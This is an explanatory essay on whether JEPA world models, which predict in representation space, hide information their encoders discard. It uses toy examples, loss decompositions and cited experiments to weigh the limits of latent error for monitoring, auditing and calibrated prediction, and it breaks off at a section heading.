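# Whether predicting in representation space hides what a world model cannot predict

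## How joint-embedding prediction differs from generating observations

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, often given an action. A robot can use one to test a push or a turn before it moves. Many world models generate observations, producing the next video frames from past frames and an action. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) uses a neural network called an encoder to turn each observation into a list of numbers that summarizes it, called a representation, embedding or latent. The model then predicts the representation of what comes next, without generating the next frame.

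Yann LeCun proposed the JEPA design in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he has since left to build world models at his own company, AMI, with $1bn of seed money. He argues for JEPAs because their encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable, which generative models cannot do. But a JEPA assigns no probability to observations, and its measured error cannot include anything the encoder left out. A JEPA might therefore be ignorant, or wrong, in ways that people would notice more easily in a model that generates video.

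### The parts of a JEPA

Joint-embedding prediction uses two pieces of data, x and y, such as a clip of video and the clip that follows. A context encoder turns x into a representation s_x, and a target encoder turns y into s_y. The two encoders may share all their parameters or none. A predictor takes s_x, together with an action if there is one, and predicts s_y. The distance between the prediction and s_y is the latent error, which the networks are trained to reduce. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), the position paper that introduced the design, calls this distance the "energy" of the pair. The two pieces need not follow each other in time. In I-JEPA, the version for still images, x is the visible part of a picture and y is a set of masked regions (Litman, 2026, *The Annotated JEPA*).

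Training on latent error alone would be useless, because the encoder could give every input the same representation. The predictor could then learn that one vector and reach zero error everywhere. Researchers call this collapse, and every JEPA needs something to prevent it, called an anti-collapse term. In *World Models*, the slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) lists two families of methods. Distillation uses a target encoder that slowly follows the context encoder and receives no training signal of its own. Information maximisation adds a loss term that encourages representations to vary across inputs. Some builders avoid the problem by freezing an encoder that somebody else has already trained.

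LeWorldModel is a small and unusually clean example, and a good one to keep in mind. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained it on recordings of simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into place or moving a cube with a robot arm. The recordings hold frames and actions but no rewards. The whole model has 15 million parameters, and one graphics processor can train it in a few hours. A single encoder does both encoding jobs. It takes a colour frame of 224 × 224 pixels, which is about 150,000 numbers, and returns 192. The predictor takes the representations of up to three recent frames, plus the actions, and returns 192 numbers for the next frame. The training loss has two terms:

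loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here ẑ is the predicted next representation, z is the encoder's representation of the actual next frame, Z is a batch of representations, and λ is a weight that Maes and colleagues set at 0.1. SIGReg is the anti-collapse term. It projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution of projected points along each direction is from a standard Gaussian. The Cramér-Wold theorem guarantees that a distribution that is standard Gaussian along every direction is standard Gaussian in all 192 dimensions. A collapsed encoder fails the test badly because it maps every frame to the same point.

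The Gaussian describes how representations spread out over the whole data set. LeWorldModel has no distribution over the futures that could follow from one particular moment. The prediction term rewards the encoder for leaving out what the predictor cannot get right, but SIGReg works against this by rewarding the encoder for filling 192 dimensions with variation, whatever that variation is about. In the simplest test environment, two rooms joined by a door, LeWorldModel planned worse than two rival JEPAs. Maes and colleagues suspect that the scene had too little variety to fill the Gaussian.

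A planner uses the trained model to encode the current frame and a picture of the goal. It draws 300 random action sequences and runs the predictor forward five steps on each, which covers 25 ticks of the simulator. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted representation and the goal's representation, keeps the best 30, draws 300 new sequences around those, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds. The robot then carries out the best-scoring sequence, and the search starts again from the new frame. The complete search takes under a second.

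That loop generates no images. The team trained a decoder, a network that turns the 192 numbers back into an image, only so that people could look at the result. The loop also does not compute the latent error, because the planner compares its prediction with the goal and never with what then happened. That comparison is possible once the next frame arrives, and Maes and colleagues make it in a separate test of "surprise" at teleporting objects, but the control procedure does not include it. Every term in the training loss compares representations with other representations or with a bell curve, and Eric Xing and colleagues object to JEPAs on this point.

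### Likelihood, and what it buys

Maes and colleagues contrast their own world model with generative ones, including IRIS, DIAMOND, Genie and DreamerV4. These act as learned simulators, often of video games such as Minecraft or Counter-Strike. They take past frames and an action and output the next frame, which a person can view.

All generative models produce something people can look at, but only some also give a usable likelihood, meaning the probability or probability density the model assigned to the observation that followed. A model that writes a frame as a string of discrete tokens outputs a probability for each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the frame's tokens gives the probability of the frame. For a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, the likelihood usually takes extra computation and is an estimate or a bound. A network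 that outputs one best-guess frame gives no likelihood unless someone assumes a spread around that guess.

The use of such a probability is easiest to see with two outcomes. A car approaches a fork, and cars in this situation go left 70% of the time. A model assigns a probability to "left". The log score penalises the model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the branch the car took.

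| Stated probability of left | Penalty if the car goes left | Penalty if it goes right | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

In general, a model gets the lowest average penalty when the probability it assigns equals the true frequency. If the true chance of left is p and the model assigns it q, the average penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p. Overconfidence brings the largest penalties, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability assigned to the actual outcome approaches zero. An outsider needs only the assigned probabilities and a record of what happened to compute the penalty and to check calibration, which is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the events occur.

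Suppose a JEPA represents the outcome at the fork with a single number, −1 for a car on the left branch and +1 for a car on the right. A predictor that outputs one number and minimises squared error will settle on the average, 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.4, which represents neither branch. The latent error is 0.36 when the car goes left and 1.96 when it goes right. In this toy case, a reader who knows the two codes can work out the 70% chance of going left from −0.4. The reader can't do this when the representation has 192 numbers and nobody has written down the codes for the outcomes.

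### LeCun's reason for dropping detail

A model that assigns a likelihood to whole frames has to account for everything in them, and most of a street scene is asphalt and leaves. LeCun argued in 2022 that nobody can accurately predict details such as carpet texture, leaves moving in the wind or ripples on a pond over long stretches without enormous resources, and that a model that must output pixels cannot leave them out. A generative model can use an auxiliary variable to represent what it cannot predict, but the leaves still have to appear in the picture. An encoder can give every arrangement of the leaves the same representation, so that the model no longer has to predict them. When Meta introduced I-JEPA, it added that generative methods make mistakes no person would make because they focus on irrelevant detail, and pointed to generated hands with extra fingers.

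Leaves are the easy case. Whether the car ahead turns left or right is also unpredictable, and a driver had better not ignore it. For this LeCun proposed a different device, a latent variable z. It is an extra input to the predictor that stands for whatever the future depends on and the past does not reveal. With z = 0 the predictor outputs the representation of the car on the left branch, and with z = 1 that of the car on the right. Running through the values of z gives a set of plausible futures. When the real future arrives, the model's energy is the latent error under the best-fitting value:

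F(x, y) = min over z of D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

Training must keep z small. If z had as many dimensions as s_y, the predictor could copy it to the output, and the energy would be zero for every future, so the model would rule nothing out. During planning, the system draws samples of z, makes one prediction per sample, and can then choose actions that keep both the average cost and its variance low.

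So the original design allowed for uncertainty about the future, but it gave probability a secondary role. LeCun states that the energy need not be the logarithm of any probability, and the design uses a distribution only when the planner samples z.

LeCun's argument still has a gap, which he nearly acknowledges. He wants the encoder to discard irrelevant detail and z to capture relevant uncertainty, but none of his four training criteria measures relevance. They favour s_x and s_y that carry as much information as possible about their inputs, an s_y that is easy to predict, and a z that carries little information. He writes that what gets represented then depends implicitly on the architecture of the encoders and the predictor, and he proposes adding small outputs that predict variables already known to matter. Without those outputs, training for predictability encourages the encoder to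 discard a pedestrian stepping off the kerb as much as the leaves, and only the information criteria counteract this.

Dropping detail may still be right. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) argues that a representation is better when it keeps what its task requires, and that keeping more does not in itself improve it. Kim places LeWorldModel between models that reconstruct every pixel and models that keep only what is relevant to reward. But Kim also restates a standard result that a state can be sufficient to predict future observations and still lose distinctions that matter for choosing an action.

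LeCun makes almost the same case for dropping detail in his recent talks. In his April 2026 slides, he says JEPAs can "ignore irrelevant and unpredictable details" and advises researchers to abandon probabilistic models for energy-based ones. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes him saying in an interview that unpredictable detail is left out of the representation "so that the prediction can be reliable". 网易's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026), a Chinese transcript of his November talk to roboticists, includes an editors' note summarizing his view that models should learn the abstract regularities that are actually predictable and that help a machine act.

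The latent variable z now has a smaller role. In September 2025 LeCun (2025) still wrote on a slide that a predictive model "should represent multiple predictions". The April 2026 slide on training JEPAs has terms for maximising information and minimising prediction error, but none for z. Another slide does include z, in an example about planning a trip from New York to Paris, where traffic and the choice of airport are open questions. LeWorldModel, which the same slides present as a JEPA world model, has no z and returns one vector for a given history and action.

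雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a transcript of his September 2026 keynote to computer-vision researchers, includes an example from its editors to explain his view. If a camera points at the corner of a room, the next frames depend on whether somebody walks in, which no earlier frame reveals. This is a fair argument against predicting pixels, but a poor one for discarding whether somebody walked in. Without the latent variable z, either a JEPA's encoder drops the visitor or its predictor averages over the two outcomes.

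### Four things that might be hidden

Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty is the spread in outcomes that remains however much a model learns. Model ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) is the uncertainty that more data or training would remove. In his 2022 paper, LeCun attributes aleatoric uncertainty to a world that is random, chaotic, or partly out of view. He attributes epistemic uncertainty to sensors that give only part of the picture, a representation that lacks needed information, a network that is too limited, and too little training data.

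The representation that lacks needed information fits awkwardly there. A different encoder would cure it, but more data under the same loss might not, because the loss may be what removed the information in the first place. It deserves a separate entry when one asks what a JEPA could hide. The fork in the road serves for all four entries:

- Content the encoder dropped. The encoder gives the same representation to a car on the left branch and a car on the right. Both pictures then belong to one level set, the set of all inputs that the encoder represents identically. The latent error comes out the same whichever way the car goes, and it can be zero.
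- The spread of possible futures. The encoder keeps the branch, but the predictor returns a single vector such as the −0.4 above, with nothing attached to mark it as a compromise between two outcomes.
- A wrong prediction. The predictor returns the representation of the left branch, and the car goes right.
- An unfamiliar input. Flood water covers the fork, and no training clip looked like that. The encoder still returns its 192 numbers and the predictor returns 192 more. Neither has an output that means "never seen".

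LeWorldModel's representation probably drops, or at least badly blurs, some information about the scene. On the cube task, Maes and colleagues could recover the cube's position from the representation but had trouble recovering its orientation, as they did with the two rival models.

Latent error does not reflect content that the encoder dropped. It increases when the predictor gets a property wrong, provided the encoder kept that property, but it also increases when several futures are possible, which makes it hard to interpret. In the toy example, the best predictor under squared error has an error of 1.96 when the car turns right, and a predictor that wrongly committed to the left branch has an error of 4. Somebody who sees only one large error, on an unknown scale, cannot tell whether the model is bad or the outcome was just unlikely.

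### Three reasons to want to know

A monitor that detects errors while the model runs needs a number that rises in time to act on, without human review or labels. Latent error partly meets this need because it takes very little compute, but it can be calculated only after the frame it concerns has arrived. In LeWorldModel, the robot carries out 25 ticks of a plan before the planner uses a new frame. A monitor could check the frames in between, but it could not use latent error to reject a plan before the robot started on it. To do that, it would need the model to flag unreliable predictions in advance.

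Auditing the model from outside is slower but allows better tools. A safety team or a customer runs the finished model on cases where the truth is known, to find out what it represents and where it fails. If the model generates video, the auditor can inspect it directly, and anybody can see a fault like the extra fingers in Meta's example. With a JEPA, the auditor first has to train a decoder or a probe (a small model that reads one property from a fixed representation), and then has to consider whether a failure lies in the model or in the tool.

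The most demanding task is to report a probability that others can check, such as a 70% chance that the car goes left. The event must be defined outside the model, the probabilities of all outcomes must sum to one, and someone must keep a record from which to compute a log score. A latent error meets none of these conditions as it stands. LeCun notes that many energy functions can be converted into probabilities through a Gibbs distribution, which makes the probability of an outcome proportional to e raised to minus its energy. For LeWorldModel's squared error, this would give a single bell-shaped distribution centred on the predicted vector, and someone would have to choose its width. At the fork, the distribution would peak at −0.4, where no car ever goes.

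## What an error measured in representation space leaves out

Anyone with a trained JEPA can test its predictions by computing the latent error once the next frame arrives, and the model can fail this test. But the model's own encoder produces the representation that the prediction is compared with, so the test covers only what the encoder kept and measures mistakes on the encoder's own scale.

### Splitting the log loss

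Let c be what the model knows already, meaning the past frames and the action. Let x be the next frame and z = f(x) its representation. A digital frame is discrete, so a model can assign a probability to each possible frame. And because the encoder f is a fixed function, the frame determines its representation, which makes the probability of x the same as the probability of x and z together:

p(x | c) = p(x, z | c) = p(z | c) · p(x | z, c)

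Taking negative logarithms gives

−log p(x | c) = −log p(z | c) − log p(x | z, c)

The left side is the log loss on the frame. The right side is the sum of two terms, neither of which can be negative. The representation term, −log p(z | c), is the log loss on the representation. The leftover term, −log p(x | z, c), is the log loss on picking out the actual frame from its level set, the set of all frames that share that representation.

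Latent error measures at most the representation term. Even for that term, squared distance matches −log p(z | c) only if the model's uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width, an assumption that failed in the fork-in-the-road example. A JEPA's loss does not include the leftover term, which can be arbitrarily large even when the latent error is zero.

The scale of the error is also hard to interpret. *Social-JEPA* (2026), a study of separately trained JEPAs that end up with similar representations, points out that a model with zero latent error keeps zero error under any invertible linear change of its representations, provided the predictor changes to match. When the error is above zero, such a change can alter it without affecting what the model can predict. For example, halving every representation cuts the squared error to a quarter. An anti-collapse term like SIGReg prevents this by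 fixing the variance in every direction, but the error is then measured relative to the spread of the training data in that encoder's representations. An error of 1 cannot be converted into centimetres, and it need not mean the same thing in two different models.

### A lamp that nobody can predict

Suppose a block slides along a track at a known speed, next to a lamp that is on or off at random at every step. A perfect model predicts the block's position exactly but can do no better than assign a probability of one half to each state of the lamp. A generative model's log loss is therefore at least −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats a step, however long it trains. (A nat is the unit of log loss under the natural logarithm.) A JEPA whose encoder keeps the block's position and drops the lamp has zero latent error at every step. Its representation term is also zero, and all 0.693 nats are in the leftover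 term.

If the lamp is decorative, this is LeCun's case of the leaves, and dropping it is sensible. But suppose it is an alarm, lit 1% of the time. The best achievable log loss is now

−0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99 = 0.056 nats a step

which is small because "off" is nearly always right. A model that gave the alarm a chance of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 nats on the step when it lights, against 4.6 for a model that gave it 1%. Over a thousand steps, with about ten alarms, the overconfident model runs up 138 nats and the best possible model 56. From that gap an auditor can conclude that the model is badly wrong about alarms.

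The JEPA without the lamp yields no such number, because its latent error is zero whether the alarm is on or off. The planner also cannot distinguish two predicted futures that differ only in the alarm, since they have the same representation and therefore the same distance to the goal.

The generative model does have an advantage here, but it is harder to use on camera images. The log loss of a whole frame sums contributions from every pixel or token, so 13.8 nats can go unnoticed in a total of many thousands. The auditor has to break the loss down by region or query the model directly about the alarm.

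### When the encoder cannot drop the lamp

Everything above assumes an encoder that drops the lamp, but training may not produce one in the simplest possible JEPA. Suppose the observation consists of the block's position u, scaled to variance 1, and the lamp's state l, coded +1 for on and −1 for off. Because the lamp is a coin flip, l also has variance 1, and it is independent of u. The encoder is linear, so it multiplies the pair by a 2 × 2 matrix W. The anti-collapse term requires two uncorrelated outputs with variance 1 each, which means W Wᵀ = I. W is therefore a rotation or a reflection. Both are invertible, so the encoder's output must retain the lamp's state.

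The best predictor gets the position right and predicts zero, the average, for the lamp. What remains is

‖W(0, l)‖² = l² = 1

at every step. So this JEPA has not hidden the lamp, but its error is a steady 1 that no amount of training lowers, and it is as ambiguous as the error at the fork.

If the encoder has one output instead of two, the result reverses. The matrix is now a single row (a, b) with a² + b² = 1, and the lamp contributes an unavoidable error of b². The loss is lowest at b = 0, where the representation omits the lamp. The data and the lamp's importance are the same as before, so the reversal comes only from the change in width.

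A linear encoder with two outputs has to scale the rare alarm signal to a variance of 1, which puts "off" at about −0.1 and "on" at about +9.95. The table compares the penalties for a predictor that assigns the alarm its correct probability of 1% per step and for one that assigns it a probability of one in a million.

| Measure | Alarm off | Alarm on | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, 1% expected | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.056 |
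| Log loss, one in a million expected | 0.00 | 13.8 | 0.138 |
| Latent error, alarm kept, 1% expected | 0.01 | 99 | 1.00 |
| Latent error, alarm kept, one in a million expected | 0.00 | 101 | 1.01 |
| Latent error, alarm dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Monitoring this encoder's latent error would certainly reveal the alarm, since the error jumps from 0.01 to 99, and this is an advantage of the JEPA. But latent error barely distinguishes the good predictor from the overconfident one. Squared error cannot exceed the squared distance between the codes for "on" and "off", whereas log loss has no upper limit.

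The example also favors JEPAs because it assumes a linear encoder, and real encoders are not linear. A nonlinear encoder could put the block's rough position in one output and the fine remainder in the other. Both outputs would vary fully and be predictable, so the encoder could leave out the lamp after all. Theorists have proved that a JEPA must retain the world's variables in some less trivial settings, but only under further assumptions.

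### Which features survive training

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, ran an experiment very similar to the lamp example. The images were 12 × 12 pixels, with a background of stripes that moved predictably and a 3 × 3 patch in one corner that was on or off at random. Whether the patch was on determined which action earned a reward. Pendharkar trained the same encoder with several losses, then tried to read the patch's state from the frozen representation with a linear probe, for which chance is 0.50.

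The probe's accuracy was 0.51 on the JEPA's representation, which carried an estimated 0.00 nats of information about the patch. With an encoder trained to reconstruct images, the accuracy was 1.00 and the estimate was 0.69 nats, the maximum for a coin flip. The JEPA had not collapsed, since its representation still varied in about 40 directions, but none of them carried information about the patch. Widening the representation from 16 outputs to 1,024 raised the probe's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. The linear example suggests that enough width forces the encoder to represent the lamp. Width didn't have that effect here, presumably because a nonlinear encoder can always find more to represent in a moving background.

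Unpredictability doesn't explain all of Pendharkar's results. In another version, the agent's action switched the patch, and one of the JEPAs received the action. That model could have predicted the patch, yet the probe still scored 0.51. So a representation can omit a feature even when keeping it would not increase the prediction error.

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, have a better account of such cases. They argue that features do not survive one by one, and they prove that an ideally trained encoder keeps the set of features S that maximises

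I(Y_t(S); Y_{t+1}(S))

among the sets that exactly fill the space the anti-collapse term allows. Y_t(S) stands for the values of those features now, Y_{t+1}(S) for their values one step later, and I for mutual information, the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. A traffic light whose next colour is random adds an unpredictable item to the set. But its present colour also helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will move, and if the cyclist is in the set, that can pay for the light.

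They tested this on collages of two photographs and a two-coloured light, using a representation of only three numbers. At each step, one photograph stayed and the other was replaced with a new one. The light's next colour was always a coin flip, but they varied how often its present colour determined which photograph would be replaced. The more often it did, the better a probe could read the light's colour from the representation. In a related test with collages of four pictures, strengthening the link between two of them made the other two harder to read, although nothing about those two had changed.

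On this account, whether a feature survives depends on its consequences within the picture. An alarm that stops the conveyor belt has a fair chance of surviving, but one that summons somebody from the next room does not, unless that person appears on camera within the time step the model trains on. Levy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an earlier finding about the video game Pong, where a JEPA kept the score and suppressed the ball. The score is very easy to predict because it hardly changes from one step to the next. They also cite a team that added a small pattern to the images and held it fixed through each sequence, after which the pattern took over most of the representation.

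The anti-collapse method matters as well. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (2024), analysed JEPAs made of deep linear networks and trained by distillation. They found a bias towards features with a high regression coefficient, ρ = E[yx] / E[x²], where x is the feature's value in the input and y its value in the target. It is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of y from x. *CaMBRAIN* (2026), a paper on recordings of brain activity, restates their theorem. An encoder with L layers ends up giving a feature the weight ρ^L if it belongs to a JEPA, and ρ^(L/(L+1)) if it belongs to a masked autoencoder, a model that reconstructs missing parts of its input. With five layers, the weights come out as follows:

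| ρ | Weight in the JEPA | Weight in the masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

So a JEPA of this kind almost completely removes a half-predictable feature that reconstruction would keep. It removes the coin-flip lamp completely, since the lamp has ρ = 0. The earlier linear encoder had to keep the lamp at full strength because its variance was fixed.

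The bottom row also shows that when the target is the next frame, training by reconstruction does no more than training a JEPA to make the encoder keep the lamp's present state, because that state doesn't help predict the next frame. The generative model's loss still includes the lamp, since its output has to contain one. Pendharkar's reconstruction encoder kept the patch perfectly, so it must have been reconstructing the current frame, which is an easier case for reconstruction than predicting the next one.

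For still images, the shape of the mask has a similar influence. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, trained small versions of I-JEPA on 100 classes of photographs, hiding the same number of patches in different arrangements. A linear probe then named the object in the picture correctly 64.3% of the time when the hidden patches formed four blocks, 40.8% when they were scattered at random, and 40.3% when they formed strips one patch tall.

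Their explanation starts from the loss. If t is the target representation and x_C the visible part of the image, the lowest loss any predictor can reach with encoder f is E Var[t | f(x_C)], which is never below E Var[t | x_C]. The two are equal when f(x_C) keeps everything in the visible part that helps to predict the average target. Statisticians call this sufficiency, and keeping more information than this does not lower the loss. When the hidden strip is thin, blending the colours on either side may be sufficient, so the encoder need not recognise the dog. The target comes from a slowly updated copy of the same encoder, so a shallow encoder also produces shallow targets, which can be predicted well from its output.

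Xie and Alanwar checked this by freezing the target encoder, which shrank the gap between random and block masks from 19 points to 1.5. When the model had to predict pixels, the best and worst masks were 7 points apart, compared with 25 for a JEPA. The models were small, and object recognition is only one way to measure what a representation contains. Still, the frozen-encoder result is good evidence that much of the problem comes from measuring error against a target that changes with the model. The masks that helped object recognition also tended to leave less pixel detail in the representation.

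### Xing and colleagues' case for keeping a decoder

*Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues for bringing the decoder back into training. One of its arguments is a proof that the latent loss alone permits collapse, which supporters of predicting in representation space also accept.

They add that anti-collapse terms are hard to tune and understand, a fair criticism for much of the field's history. *LeJEPA* (2025), which LeCun wrote with Randall Balestriero, compares designing anti-collapse criteria to "a game of Whac-A-Mole" and says that models can satisfy many of them with degenerate representations. The paper introduced SIGReg, which has clearer guarantees but still rewards variation of any kind.

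Their more ambitious argument is a theorem comparing the two kinds of error. Suppose there is a decoder such that decoding any representation and encoding the result again gets back to within a small distance ε of the start. Then, they state,

latent error ≤ generative error + ε

where the generative error is the distance between the decoded prediction and the actual next frame. They conclude that latent error "can miss semantically important mistakes" that a generative loss would penalise.

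The inequality is wrong as stated. It also requires an encoder that does not stretch distances. Multiplying every representation by ten, and adjusting the predictor and decoder to match, leaves the decoded picture and therefore the generative error unchanged, but makes the latent error ten times larger. When ε = 0, no other term in the inequality offsets that increase.

Their conclusion doesn't depend on the theorem, though, because the lamp example is enough to establish it. If the encoder keeps only the block's position and the decoder always draws the lamp switched off, encoding a decoded picture returns the representation it came from, so ε = 0. The latent error is zero, but the picture is wrong whenever the lamp is on.

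Their remedy, generative latent prediction, still predicts a representation, but a decoder turns the prediction into an observation, and the training loss compares that observation with the real one. The model must learn from pixels but need not reason in them. *PAN* (2025), which describes the first model built this way, responds to LeCun's objection that reconstruction is wasteful by arguing that the decoder need not be perfect, as long as its training signal comes from observations. Its successor, *PAN 2* (2026), builds on a video generator. LeCun and Xing debated the question in person at a spring school in Morocco in 2026. According to French Tech Journal's *What does it mean for AI to understand the world?*, Xing keeps reconstruction to test whether the model has understood the signal and does not claim that it is the final goal.

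A pixel loss would help with the alarm, because the alarm would count towards the loss and an auditor could check whether a decoded prediction contains it. But the loss in the 2025 essay is the distance between one predicted picture and the actual frame, and it involves no stated probability. If a coin flip decides whether a lamp is lit, a model that minimises squared error would draw the lamp half lit. A pixel loss also doesn't single out "semantically important" mistakes. It penalises visible mistakes according to how many pixels they cover and how bright those pixels are, so a small alarm can count for less than a gust of wind in a tree.

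The evidence on how a decoder affects the representation is mixed. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) compares agents that learn by predicting observations with agents that learn by predicting their own representations. Predicting observations generally led agents to represent the body's next movement better, while predicting representations tended to help them represent its present state.

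### Sufficient for which task

A defender of JEPAs can accept nearly everything above and reply that a model's state only needs to contain enough for the task, not the whole scene. For control, "enough" has an exact meaning: two histories may share a representation if every action has the same best achievable long-run reward after either of them. A state that meets this standard may still be useless for drawing the room. Kim notes that systems built for control, such as DeepMind's MuZero, have moved away from faithful reconstruction for this reason. The idea is also widespread outside the JEPA literature. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) show that many seemingly different methods in reinforcement learning are based on states that predict their own future.

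*Panel Discussion*, aadimnepal's notes on a 2026 workshop, includes an example from LeCun. A program that handles a list of a million numbers may need to know only whether the list is sorted to plan its next step. If so, leaving out the numbers themselves is not a hidden error.

I think this is a good answer to the objection that JEPAs discard information, but it does little to address the objection that nobody can tell when they have discarded too much.

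MuZero trains on rewards, so its loss depends on the task, whereas LeWorldModel's loss includes nothing about a task. In his slides, LeCun says such training should find "representations that allow to make predictions", a standard that an encoder recording only position meets perfectly. According to the workshop notes, LeCun partly accepts this criticism, and told the panel that generic information maximisation would not be enough and that training would need some bias towards the kinds of features a model should learn.

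Somebody who knows what matters may need only a few labels to supply that bias. When Pendharkar added reward labels to 2% of the training steps, the probe's accuracy on the patch rose from chance to 0.77, and with 5% it reached 1.00. The model trained on rewards also left out patches that had no effect on reward, while the reconstruction encoder kept them. Pendharkar makes no claims about large pretrained models, and the percentages are not estimates of how much labeling real robots would need.

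Adding a known variable can also affect how well the representation captures other variables. When Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing one picture in their four-picture collage, the representation of that picture and its partner improved, but the other pair became harder to read from it. They trained only once per setting, with a three-number representation, but the result suggests that an engineer who adds an output for the alarm should check whether the representation has lost other information.

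Latent error does not show whether an encoder has dropped something important, since it is zero whether the missing object is a decorative lamp or an alarm. Pendharkar could find the missing patch because the simulator recorded its true state in every frame and somebody had thought to look for it.

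## Proofs that a JEPA retains a data density or the world's variables

The lamp example shows that a JEPA can reach zero latent error after its encoder has dropped something important. Two theorems limit how much an encoder can drop. *Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) proves that an encoder with Gaussian representations must reflect how common different inputs are, and gives a formula for estimating this from the trained encoder. A proof from May 2026 gives conditions under which a JEPA must keep every variable that determines the scene's appearance. If these results covered ordinary world models, a JEPA would hide much less than the lamp example suggests.

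### From Gaussian representations to a density

In a simple example, an encoder maps one number to another between 0 and 1, and training forces its outputs to spread out evenly over that range. Of the inputs, 90% are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The encoder has to map the common inputs to nine-tenths of the output range, with a slope of 0.9, and the rare ones to the last tenth, with a slope of 0.1. The logs of the slopes differ by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 2.2, which is exactly the difference between the log densities, so someone could recover the data's density from the slopes without seeing the data.

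For any smooth, increasing encoder f of this kind,

p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · f′(x)

where p_X is the density of the inputs and p_Z the density of the outputs. If p_Z is flat, the density of an input is proportional to the slope there.

An image encoder has many slopes at once, and its Jacobian is the table that holds them. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes slightly. LeWorldModel's Jacobian has 192 rows and about 150,000 columns. Its singular values summarize the stretching: a tiny ball of changes around an image becomes a tiny ellipsoid of changes in the representation, and each singular value σ is the length of one of the ellipsoid's half-axes divided by the radius of the ball. Multiplying the nonzero singular values gives the factor by which the encoder scales volume in the directions it responds to, and this factor takes the place of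 the slope. Balestriero and colleagues call its logarithm the JEPA-SCORE:

JEPA-SCORE(x) = log σ₁ + log σ₂ + … + log σ_r

The formula leaves out p_Z, although a Gaussian density is not constant. The justification given is that in high dimensions, nearly all vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian lie close to a sphere, and the density is constant on that sphere. For vectors with 192 entries, the squared length averages 192, with a standard deviation of about 20.

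The omitted term, half the squared length, has a standard deviation of 9.8 nats for 192 numbers, so it can be ignored only if the Jacobian term varies much more. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) checked this in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* using Glow, an invertible generative model for which both terms are easy to compute. Across test images, the full log density had a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the Jacobian term and only 0.59 with the squared-length term. This supports omitting the squared-length term when ranking images, at least in Glow.

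### How closely the score tracks rarity

Balestriero and colleagues first tested the score on artificial data from mixtures of Gaussians, where the true log density is available. They trained encoders to produce Gaussian representations, and correlated JEPA-SCORE with the truth:

| Training samples | 64 input dimensions | 128 input dimensions | 256 input dimensions | 512 input dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
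| 512 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 1,024 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 2,048 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The encoders had clearly picked up the density. More data usually helped, though not in the 256-dimensional case. But correlation ignores scale and offset, so a score that doubled every difference would have the same correlation. The test shows that the score ranks inputs fairly well, but not whether a gap of 5 in the score means a gap of 5 nats.

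Nobody knows the true density of real images, so Balestriero and colleagues compared data sets. They scored 5,000 images each from ImageNet (photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and a collection of galaxy images, using I-JEPA and two other pretrained encoders, DINOv2 and MetaCLIP. Galaxies scored much lower than photographs. Encoders with larger pretraining sets assigned lower probabilities to both digits and galaxies than an I-JEPA trained on about a million ImageNet photographs did. Balestriero and colleagues suggest using such scores to judge whether a model is ready for a new kind of image, as an auditor would want to do for the flooded fork in the road.

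The score also varies with how plain a picture is, as well as how rare it is. Lu and colleagues computed the same Jacobian score for I-JEPA on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It had a rank correlation of 0.58 with how far JPEG compression could shrink the image, so plainer pictures tended to score higher. Likelihoods from generative models also tend to be higher for plainer pictures. This may explain why, in the original paper, high-scoring bird pictures showed birds in flight and low-scoring ones showed birds sitting, because a bird in flight often has plain sky behind it. It can't explain the low scores for MNIST, because a digit on a blank background is a very simple picture.

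The evidence from DINOv2 is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) used DINOv2's JEPA-SCORE to steer an image generator towards unusual pictures. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest scores, 60% were birds and 24% were planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. Park and Um conclude that the score captures what is rare in the world. But Lu and colleagues found that DINOv2's ranking of CIFAR-10 images barely correlated with the rankings of the generative models they tested. They suspect that enlarging the small images for DINOv2 disturbs its scores. The anomaly disappeared on full-size ImageNet photographs, where DINOv2 also favoured simple images.

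### Equal scores inside a level set

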